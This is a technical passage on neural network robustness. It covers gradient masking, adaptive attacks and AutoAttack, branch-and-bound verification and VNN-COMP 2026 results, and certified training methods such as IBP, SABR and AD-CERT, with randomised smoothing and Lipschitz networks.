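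Masking also happens by accident. One-step adversarial training can curve the loss so that FGSM's single step misses the violations, and very large scores can make the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero. Researchers can produce masking on purpose too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, some with planted violations that PGD has difficulty finding. The problems test whether a verifier wrongly reports a proof when an attack can't expose the mistake.

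Several results in an evaluation suggest masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD with a sensible step size. PGD can reach every point that the one-step attack can, so it should do at least as well.
- An attack that uses no gradients, or that borrows adversarial examples from another network, succeeds more often than an attack that uses the network's own gradients.
- A gradient attack finds hardly more violations than random sampling.
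- Accuracy under attack stays high at a very large ε. At ε = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image. The network gives that image one class, so it can be robust only on images of that class. With ten equally common classes, any accuracy above 10% means the attack missed violations.

A network can pass all of these checks and still have violations that the attack misses.

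### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Gradient masking misled many researchers who proposed defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Most relied on masked gradients, and attacks that worked around the masking broke them. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was among those that held up. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke another group of published defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them properly.

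Both teams used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. The attack on the rounding defence is a simple example. The results of adaptive attacks are hard to compare because designing them takes skill and effort, and two people may design attacks of very different strength for the same defence.

AutoAttack makes comparison easier by running the same four attacks on every classifier. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the closest input at which the class changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random squares of pixels and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Combining attacks helps because they can succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 30% of images, together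 they may break anywhere from 30% to 60%.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. For example, the MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 network was more robust than the original under AutoAttack, but not under an attack adapted to its added operator. Researchers should therefore run both AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on a defence with an unusual component.

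AutoAttack tests whether the predicted class changes, so it doesn't cover logical specifications in general. To test those, researchers usually run PGD or Auto-PGD on a logical loss, and the result depends heavily on which loss they choose.

### Testing with the attack used in training

Adversarial training can lower its loss by removing violations or by making them harder to find. Testing with the same search cannot distinguish these cases, and it also misses any violations that the search was unable to find from the start.

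In the 2026 study of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), Flinkow and colleagues attacked the networks trained with each logic using both that logic's own loss and the QLL loss. The Gödel networks withstood the attack with their own loss but not the one with the QLL loss, which was typical of the fuzzy logics. The next table gives the results for classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, averaged over five training runs. The last three columns show how often the property held.

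| Training | Accuracy | Random inputs | Attack with the training loss | Attack with the QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 94.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| Product | 97.6% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% |
| STL variant | 97.7% | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

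The Gödel figures show one of the warning signs. The attack using the training loss found a violation for 5.3% of images, while random inputs violated the property 4.7% of the time, so following the gradient was barely more effective than random sampling.

With a fuzzy loss, the search stalls at any input that satisfies the property, and about 95% of random starting points satisfy it even for an ordinary network. When the search stalls there, the logical loss contributes nothing to the parameter update. Training with a fuzzy logic was therefore close to ordinary training, and these networks probably didn't learn to mask their violations. This explains why they match the ordinary network in accuracy and also fail almost completely under the QLL attack.

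The second attack gives a fairer comparison but is not neutral. The QLL-trained network is again attacked with the loss it was trained on, so its 67.8% could also be too high. A verifier can check this figure without using an attack.

### How a complete verifier works

A verifier looks for an input x that satisfies the premise P(x) but violates the conclusion Q(f(x)), and it proves the property by showing that no such input exists. VNN-LIB, the usual file format for these problems, describes the violation rather than the property, so engineers have to negate their requirements by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. For classification robustness with ten classes, "the true class scores highest" becomes "class 0 scores at least as high as the true class, or class 1 does, or …", with one alternative for each of the nine other classes. "Sat" then means that the network violates the property,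 and "unsat" means that the verifier has proved it.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one outputs either zero or its input, so if we knew which case applied to every ReLU, the network would be a linear function and its lowest margin would be easy to compute. A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, first computes bounds, then splits the problem into these cases if the bounds are inconclusive.

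Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 0.6 − max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The lowest margin is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network always answers correctly. A verifier can try to prove this in three stages:

1. **Bound each ReLU separately.** The first outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. This proves nothing, because it ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x.
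2. **Bound each ReLU by a line.** The line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above the first ReLU, and any line a(x − 0.5) with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the second. With a = 0 the margin is again at least −0.4, but with a = 0.25 it is at least −0.15. This is the best bound that these lines give, and it is still negative.
3. **Split the first ReLU.** If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.6. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x, and the line with a = 0.5 gives a margin of at least 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the property is proved.

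If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the property would be false. Splitting the second ReLU as well would leave the case 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, where the margin is 0.4 − x. The margin is lowest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.1, and running the network on that input confirms the violation. A verifier would find the violation in the earlier one-ReLU example in the same way, although PGD could not move from its starting point at the centre of the ball.

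This strategy is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, uses gradient ascent to choose slopes such as a and computes bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, another entrant, borrows a technique from logic solvers, which use each contradiction they find to rule out other cases without examining them.

Only ReLUs that can switch within the region need splitting. Splitting k such ReLUs gives up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion for k = 30, though a good bound can settle many cases together. A larger ε lets more ReLUs switch and loosens the bounds, so proofs usually get harder.

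### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

The problem is in NP because, given which ReLUs are on and which are off at some violating input, linear programming can find a violating input with that pattern in polynomial time.

To see why the problem is as hard as any other in NP, we can turn 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "a or not b or c" with "and", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The competition includes 100 networks made from such formulas. One way to build a network of this kind, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, is as follows:

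1. For each clause, add a ReLU that detects whether it fails. For "a or not b or c" this is max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and 0 for the other seven combinations of true and false.
2. Make the first output 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. It reaches 1 only if no clause fails.
3. For each variable x, use two ReLUs to compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between. Make the second output the sum of these values.

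The verifier then searches for an input at which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula can be made true. Without the condition on the second output, the verifier could set every variable to 0.5, which would give each clause a total of 1.5. An input would then exist for every formula, including those that can't be made true.

Encoding a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses as a network takes c + 2v ReLUs, which is 700 for 100 variables and 500 clauses. A verifier that was fast on every small network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

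A claim that no violation exists is harder to check than a reported violation. The competition's organisers confirm a reported violation by running the network on it. They have no such test for the answer "proved", so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid violation. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having verifiers also output proofs that others can check.

### What "unknown" means, and which networks are within reach

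A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", but a faster verifier or a longer time limit might settle the question. The result therefore depends on the tool as well as the network. Benchmark designers can make a network harder to verify without changing its robustness, by rewriting it so that it computes the same function but more of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing is a bad strategy. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN in the main track.

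| Problems | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| All 24 sets in the main track | 100–138 million | varies | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

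The tool solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. ACAS Xu illustrates the progress, since checking some of its properties originally took days or didn't finish at all. The 94% rate doesn't carry over to the networks people use, because participants choose which problem sets to include, and many of the networks are small or specially trained to make proofs easier. The CIFAR-100 problems, however, are biased toward harder cases, because their designers removed the images for which simple bounds already gave a proof.

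The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers cut the number of layers and limited ε to 1/255 because the operations in a transformer are hard to bound.

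Time limits are a serious obstacle even for networks trained to make proof easier. On six such networks, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and timed out on 5.0% of 60,000 images. For a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it proved robustness for 60.3% of images and timed out on 14.3%. The competition includes no networks like those at the top of RobustBench. The evidence that those networks are robust comes from attacks.

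The competition results also give a rough measure of how much PGD misses. SuperSimple, an entrant that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting, found all 33 known violations in the CIFAR-100 set and 126 of 127 in the fully connected classifiers, but only 38 of 47 in ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a small input space does not guarantee that a gradient search will succeed.

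Another entrant, SobolBox, can give wrong answers because it treats a failed search as a proof. It searches for the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the range it finds contains no violation. It made no errors on ACAS Xu, but made two on a set of image generators.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

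### The 2025 Marabou experiment

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan compared attacks with proofs on the same MNIST networks. They trained one network in the ordinary way, one with DL2 and one with a fuzzy logic. The property required the raw score of the true class to be at least 3 everywhere in a ball of radius ε = 0.4. To keep verification feasible, they used a tiny architecture, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 filters and a hidden layer of 16 units.

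Auto-PGD found no violation for either network trained with a logic, so their constraint security was 100%. Flinkow and colleagues then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. They also checked smaller balls than the one used in training.

| Training | ε | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 195 | 196 | 109 |
| | 0.2 | 3 | 441 | 56 |
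| | 0.4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| DL2 | 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 |
| | 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 |
| | 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 |
| | 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.1 | 498 | 1 | 1 |
| | 0.2 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| | 0.3 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| | 0.4 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

For the DL2 network at ε = 0.4, Marabou found violations of the property on 283 of the 500 images. Even if the property held for every undecided image, it would hold for only 43.4% of the 500, compared with the 100% estimated from the attack.

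Flinkow and colleagues published a rate of 20.5% for this network, which they calculated by dividing the 73 proofs by the 356 decided images. Dividing by all 500 images gives 14.6%. The second figure is safer to report, because leaving out the undecided images assumes that they resemble the decided ones. The difference is larger at ε = 0.3, where proofs for the DL2 network cover 55.3% of decided images but 36.6% of all images.

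Flinkow and colleagues suggest that poor attack settings may partly explain the gap. But more attack steps would probably not have closed it, because both logics give the search no gradient at inputs that satisfy the property.

The ordinary network's results support this explanation. Its constraint security was 79.7%, although Marabou found a violation for every one of the 500 images, so the attack must have missed most of the violations. Flinkow and colleagues attribute the high security to the weakness of the property, which a network can satisfy by giving every class a score above 3, but the ordinary network didn't satisfy it around any of these images.

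Training with a logic still had a large effect. At ε = 0.2, Marabou proved the property for 384 images with the DL2 network and for 3 with the ordinary one. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that such training gives some formal guarantees but not strong ones. That conclusion is fair for the radius used in training, but at a quarter of that radius Marabou proved the property for nearly every image.

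### The 2026 experiments

The QLL study repeated the comparison with more logics and properties, again using Marabou with a 30-second limit. The next table compares the two attacks with the verifier. Its last column adds the proved and undecided shares to give the highest share of images that could satisfy the property. One property, for images of clothing, requires the true class to score at least as high as every type of footwear, or the reverse if the image shows footwear. Another, for photographs of dice, requires the network to report exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces.

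| Property | Training | Attack, training loss | Attack, QLL loss | Proved | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.2 | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 36.8% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 76.0% |
| Clothing or footwear, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 67.6% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 99.2% |
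| Dice, ε = 4/255 | Product | 92.2% | 30.9% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 13.7% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7% | 5.9% | 20.6% |

If an attack figure is well above the highest possible share, the attack missed violations. This happened with the training loss for every logic except QLL on the first two properties. The gap was largest for the Gödel network.

The remaining gap for QLL on digits, between 67.8% and 46.0%, has a different cause. The attack found violations for 32.2% of the test images, a higher rate than the 24.0% Marabou found among the images it checked. The gap can therefore come entirely from images on which Marabou ran out of time. The competition's leading tools use graphics processors and might settle many of these. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of properties than some other verifiers.

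The dice results show that a smooth loss doesn't always lead the search to the violations. The QLL network could satisfy the property on at most 20.6% of images, but the attack found no violation for 49.7%. One possible reason is that this formula contains "or", and QLL's smooth "or" can have a negative loss even when both of its parts are false. The test set has only 68 images, but that alone can't explain a gap of 29 percentage points.

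The 46.0% is also an average over five training runs whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, compared with 4.0 points for the result under attack. At ε = 0.1, half the radius used in training, Marabou proved the property for 88.2% of images, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points. The networks therefore seem to have been similarly robust but to have differed in how hard they were to verify at the full radius. Verification in the study took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training, even though the networks were very small.

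Neither study included a network trained with plain adversarial training. The baselines were trained without searching for violations, so beating them is weak evidence that a logical loss is better than the standard adversarial loss. For classification robustness, though, the QLL loss is the cross-entropy on rescaled scores, so the QLL network on digits is close to an adversarially trained network with an extra loss on the unchanged images. On this reading, the proofs for 46.0% of images suggest what adversarial training can achieve on a tiny network. QLL's lead over DL2 and the fuzzy logics on this property is then as much evidence for the usual adversarial loss as for the new logic.

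## Training on proven bounds instead of found attacks

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss that an attack finds in the ball, which is a lower bound on the true worst loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, which a simple verifier computes inside the training loop. For every data point,

loss that the attack finds ≤ true worst loss ≤ computed upper bound

Training can lower the loss on the attacks it finds without lowering the true worst loss. If training lowers a proven upper bound far enough, the true worst loss must fall too, and once the bound is below 0.693 the network provably gives the right answer throughout the ball. But the bound may be far above the true worst loss, so training also penalises networks that are robust but hard to bound.

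### Interval bounds, layer by layer

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which researchers began to use for training in 2018. It replaces every number in the network with a range, described by a centre c and a radius r. At the input, the centres are the pixel values and every radius is ε. The program then works through the network:

1. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b gives new centres Wc + b and new radii |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed.
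2. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).
3. These two steps repeat up to the final scores.
4. For each wrong class i, the program subtracts the highest possible score of class i from the lowest possible score of the true class. The result mᵢ is a lower bound on the margin.
5. The loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), the cross-entropy at these worst-case margins.

If the loss is below log 2, the sum is below 1, so every mᵢ is positive and the property holds.

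Take a network with two inputs and the margin

m(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1

at the data point (1, 0), with ε = 0.4. The first input lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between −0.4 and 0.4. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have centre 1 and radius 0.8, so they lie between 0.2 and 1.8. The ReLUs leave these positive ranges unchanged. The lowest margin is then 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, which proves nothing.

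The property does hold. Both units are positive everywhere in the ball, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₁ − 1, and its minimum is 0.2. Interval bounds can't prove this because they are computed separately for each unit, with x₂ = −0.4 in the first and x₂ = 0.4 in the second, even though both units depend on the same x₂. A verifier that keeps each unit as a linear function of the inputs gets exactly 0.2, because the x₂ terms cancel. At this data point the property holds for every ε below 0.5, but intervals can prove it only for ε below 0.25.

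### How intervals reshape a network

Training on the interval bound changes the network so that the bound becomes tighter. Suppose the second input has an adjustable weight w, so that the two units compute max(0, x₁ + w·x₂) and max(0, x₁ − w·x₂). The true minimum at (1, 0) is 0.2 for any w between −1.5 and 1.5, so training on attacks does not push w in either direction. The interval bound is 0.2 − 0.8|w|, so certified training shrinks w toward 0, where the bound equals the true minimum.

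Training on proven bounds can make the network misclassify other inputs. Suppose that the input (0, 2) belongs to the same class as (1, 0). Its margin is 2|w| − 1, so the network classifies it correctly only if |w| is above 0.5, but interval bounds prove the property at (1, 0) only if |w| is below 0.25. With the other weights fixed, no value of w achieves both. Real networks have more ways to adapt, but they also lose accuracy because the training rules out useful weights whose harmful effects would have cancelled anyway.

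*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, measures this pressure with a ratio called propagation tightness. The ratio is the true radius of the output range divided by the radius that intervals give, both computed on a linear approximation of the network near the data point. In the example with w = 1, the margin truly ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and intervals give −0.6 to 2.6, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the intervals are exact.

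Interval training is unstable if it starts at the full radius, so the usual procedure raises ε gradually from zero. The original version also gradually shifted the training objective's weighting from the ordinary loss towards the interval loss. Later work added an initialisation that keeps the ranges from growing from layer to layer.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, but for years researchers found that training on tighter bounds usually produced worse networks than training on intervals. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output, where they help most. In the worked example, it would compute 0.2 instead of −0.6.

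One explanation is that gradient descent can follow interval bounds more easily because they change continuously with the weights, while bounds from linear methods can jump. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within the region, a linear method has to choose the slope of the line that bounds the ReLU from below. A common rule picks slope 1 if the input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. If the range is about −1 to 1, a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope, and the lower bound for that unit alone then jumps between 0 and −1.

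The other explanation is that tightness on a fixed network matters less than tightness after training. In the example, shrinking w would not tighten a linear bound, which is already exact. Interval training forces the network into a form that is easy to bound, which also helps the verifier that checks it afterwards. Mao and colleagues sampled inputs to estimate how many ReLUs switch within the ball. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many as EDAC, a later form of adversarial training, so a complete verifier has fewer cases to check.

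Recent results suggest that poor tuning exaggerated the advantage of loose bounds. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) automatically tuned each method's settings, including some that earlier papers had fixed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their best CROWN-IBP networks clearly beat their best interval-trained ones, and the best settings kept a share of the linear bound until the end of training. At 8/255, good results required ending on almost pure interval bounds. This fits the optimisation argument, because more ReLUs switch within a larger ball, so the linear method has more slopes to choose.

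### Mixing attacks with bounds

Intervals overestimate the worst loss and attacks underestimate it, so several methods aim between the two.

SABR first runs PGD, then computes interval bounds over a small box around the point it finds. In the example, PGD moves towards x₁ = 0.6, where a box of radius 0.1 just fits inside the ball if it is centred at x₁ = 0.7. The box's interval bound is 0, which lies between the full ball's interval bound of −0.6 and the true minimum of 0.2. TAPS instead splits the network, using intervals for the first layers and PGD for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines both methods.

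MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · loss at the attacked input + α · interval loss

With two classes, the attacked loss in the example is 0.60 and the interval loss is 1.04, so α = 0.5 gives 0.82.

None of these mixtures is an upper bound on the true worst loss. SABR's small box covers only part of the ball, and an average that includes the attacked loss can fall below the true worst loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, so a verifier has to check the finished network. That guarantee isn't necessary during training, and giving it up lets the network keep more of its accuracy.

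Two newer methods train a network, the student, to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. In CC-DIST, the student copies the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which replaces the attacked loss in MTL-IBP with the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the attacked one. This gives the student a finite target for the gap between class scores. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the student's ideal gap is log(0.90/0.05) = 2.9, whereas cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap.

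Training a student to match its teacher only on clean images does not make the student robust. Without the interval term, a student trained this way at ε = 8/255 had 81.3% clean accuracy but withstood AutoAttack on only 0.5% of images, compared with 42.5% for its teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images withstood AutoAttack on 41.6%.

The interval term needs little weight. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, accuracy rose on both clean and attacked images. The share of images proven robust also rose at first, then fell sharply.

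### Scores on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's classification is proven robust. Mao and colleagues measured it for the main methods on one seven-layer convolutional network, with the same code and systematic tuning. Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on the same code and architecture. The next table combines both groups' results with published scores for CC-DIST and for SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz limit. "Withstood" means that an attack found no violation.

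| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Withstood, 2/255 | Proved, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Withstood, 8/255 | Proved, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
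| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | – | 64.6% | 55.1% | – | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | – | 56.9% | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |

Ordinary training of the seven-layer network gives 91.3% clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT lowers this by 12 points, and the network is provably robust on almost two thirds of the images. The tradeoff is much worse at 8/255, where AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 25 points below that of PGD training and the network withstands attacks on about the same share of images. The benefit of AD-CERT is that robustness is proven for nearly all of those images.

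The "about 0%" entries come from a small test. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none. If the verifier could prove 26% of all images, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. A rate that high is unlikely, because both adversarial methods gave the same result at all five settings across three data sets, but the true rate could still be above zero.

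The gap between "withstood" and "proved" is the share of images that the attack failed to break but the verifier could not prove robust. At a radius of 2/255, it is 0.1 points for interval training and 3.3 points for MTL-IBP, whose networks are more accurate but harder to verify. Verifying the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for MTL-IBP at this radius took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and gave the same ranking of trade-offs.

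Most of the differences between recent methods are smaller than the effect of tuning. At 2/255, new settings raised CROWN-IBP from 67.6% clean accuracy and 57.1% proved accuracy to 76.3% and 60.9%, a larger gain than MTL-IBP, CC-DIST or AD-CERT shows over SABR in the table. SABR reached 80.2% and 64.4%, and MTL-IBP 79.9% and 64.5%, so AD-CERT leads by about half a point on proved accuracy and is slightly behind on clean accuracy. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST in their own setup, its proved accuracy was 59.8%, compared with the published 64.6%, a much wider gap than AD-CERT's lead over the published figure.

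Many of these scores are probably also a little too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so for their main comparison. When they repeated the tuning on separate images, every method's trade-offs were worse.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, progress in provable robustness has nearly stopped for standard ReLU networks. Networks trained with interval bounds are provably robust on 35.3% of images, and those trained with the newest method, AD-CERT, on 35.8%. When Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT again with the same settings, they got 35.6%, so about half of its lead is within the variation between runs. The best adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on 73.7% of images at this radius, but it is far larger and trained on generated images, and nobody knows how much of its robustness a verifier could prove.

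The gap closes on easier data. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a network trained with AD-CERT is provably robust on 94.0% of images, with 98.9% clean accuracy. The PGD-trained network of the same size withstands attacks on 93.8%, slightly fewer. Some digits seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues found that for 452 of the 10,000 test images, none of six certified networks was proven robust. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images.

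### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to the new classifier defined by this vote, not to the original network.

A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p of more than one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

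σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.58.

The program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from samples and accepts a small chance of error. If that chance is 0.1% and every sample gives the same class, 1,000 samples give a lower limit of 0.993 and a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 samples give a radius of 0.95. *Lipschitz Thinking* lists the amount of computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks. Its advantage is that it works with any base network, including ones far too large for a verifier.

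The guarantee also suits ℓ2 better than ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the smallest ℓ2 ball containing an ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 has radius 1.74, well above the radius in either of these examples.

### Lipschitz-limited networks

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, a single forward pass can certify that the predicted class will not change within a distance of the margin divided by √2·L from the input. The Lipschitz bound holds at every input, including new ones encountered in deployment. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so the prediction may still be wrong.

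The easy way to bound L for an ordinary network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product is usually far too large. In the worked example under ℓ∞, the first layer can double a change and the final sum can double it again, so the bound on the margin's constant is 4. The margin at (1, 0) is 1, so this bound proves a safe distance of 0.25, the same limit that intervals gave. The true constant is 2, and the true safe distance is 0.5.

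Designers avoid this loss by building every layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. For ℓ2 they often use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They enforce the condition in one of three ways:

- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, though it does not quite get them there.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into weights that always satisfy the limit.
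- A modified optimiser moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't help if the margins shrink with it. Halving all the scores, for example, halves both L and the margin, so the certified radius stays the same. Training therefore uses a loss such as max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which stays positive until the certified radius for the correct class reaches ε.

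SortNet, which uses this approach, has the best proven score in the table at 8/255, 40.4%, but is well behind the mixed methods at 2/255. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of these layers, but according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

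### Certified training for controllers

The idea of an upper bound also applies to problems without images or classes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers, applies it to any condition of the form g(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where g can combine a neural controller, the equations of motion and other networks.

One important use of this training is to prove that a controlled machine settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step from every other state in a suitable region, the machine approaches the target. The engineer can train V together with the controller, and the verifier then has to check only that V(next state) < V(state) throughout the region, excluding the target. This single-step check proves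 a claim about unlimited time, which is the kind of claim needed for the gliding drone.

The older, counterexample-guided way to train such a pair is to search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data, and keep training until the search or the verifier finds no more. This is close to property-based training, except that the violations accumulate in a data set. Li and colleagues report that the method often needs a specially designed starting point and may still produce a network that is hard to verify.

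Their alternative trains on the verifier's own bound. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN consist of operations that a computer can differentiate, so the lower bound on g has a gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The procedure is:

1. Divide the region into boxes.
2. Compute a lower bound on g for each box.
3. Use the average of max(0, −bound) as the loss and update the parameters.
4. Split the boxes on which the bound stays negative, and repeat.

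Splitting the input region tightens any bound. In the worked example, the interval bound is 0.2 minus the width of the range of x₂. Over the full width of 0.8, the bound is −0.6, but cutting the range into eight equal strips raises it to 0.1 on each, so intervals alone prove the property. This kind of splitting is practical for a controller with a handful of inputs but not for an image with thousands of pixels.

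For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, the certified-trained model took a fifth as long to verify as the counterexample-trained one. This is a single comparison on a small system, and faster verification does not mean that the drone flies better. But it agrees with the image results, where networks trained on bounds are also much easier to verify. Using the same bound for training and verification also prevents the two stages from using different versions of the property, a source of error that Cordeiro and colleagues warn about.

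The same approach could extend to logical losses. DL2's sums and products never fall when the violations inside them rise, so replacing each violation with an upper bound gives an upper bound on the whole loss. A bound of zero would prove the formula throughout the region. An "or" would often be hard to prove this way, because different alternatives may hold in different parts of the region, with none holding in all of it. ACAS Xu property 2 has this form, and splitting the region would help there too. Flinkow et al. concede that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees, and name certified training as a future addition to their framework.

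### Output layers that cannot break a rule

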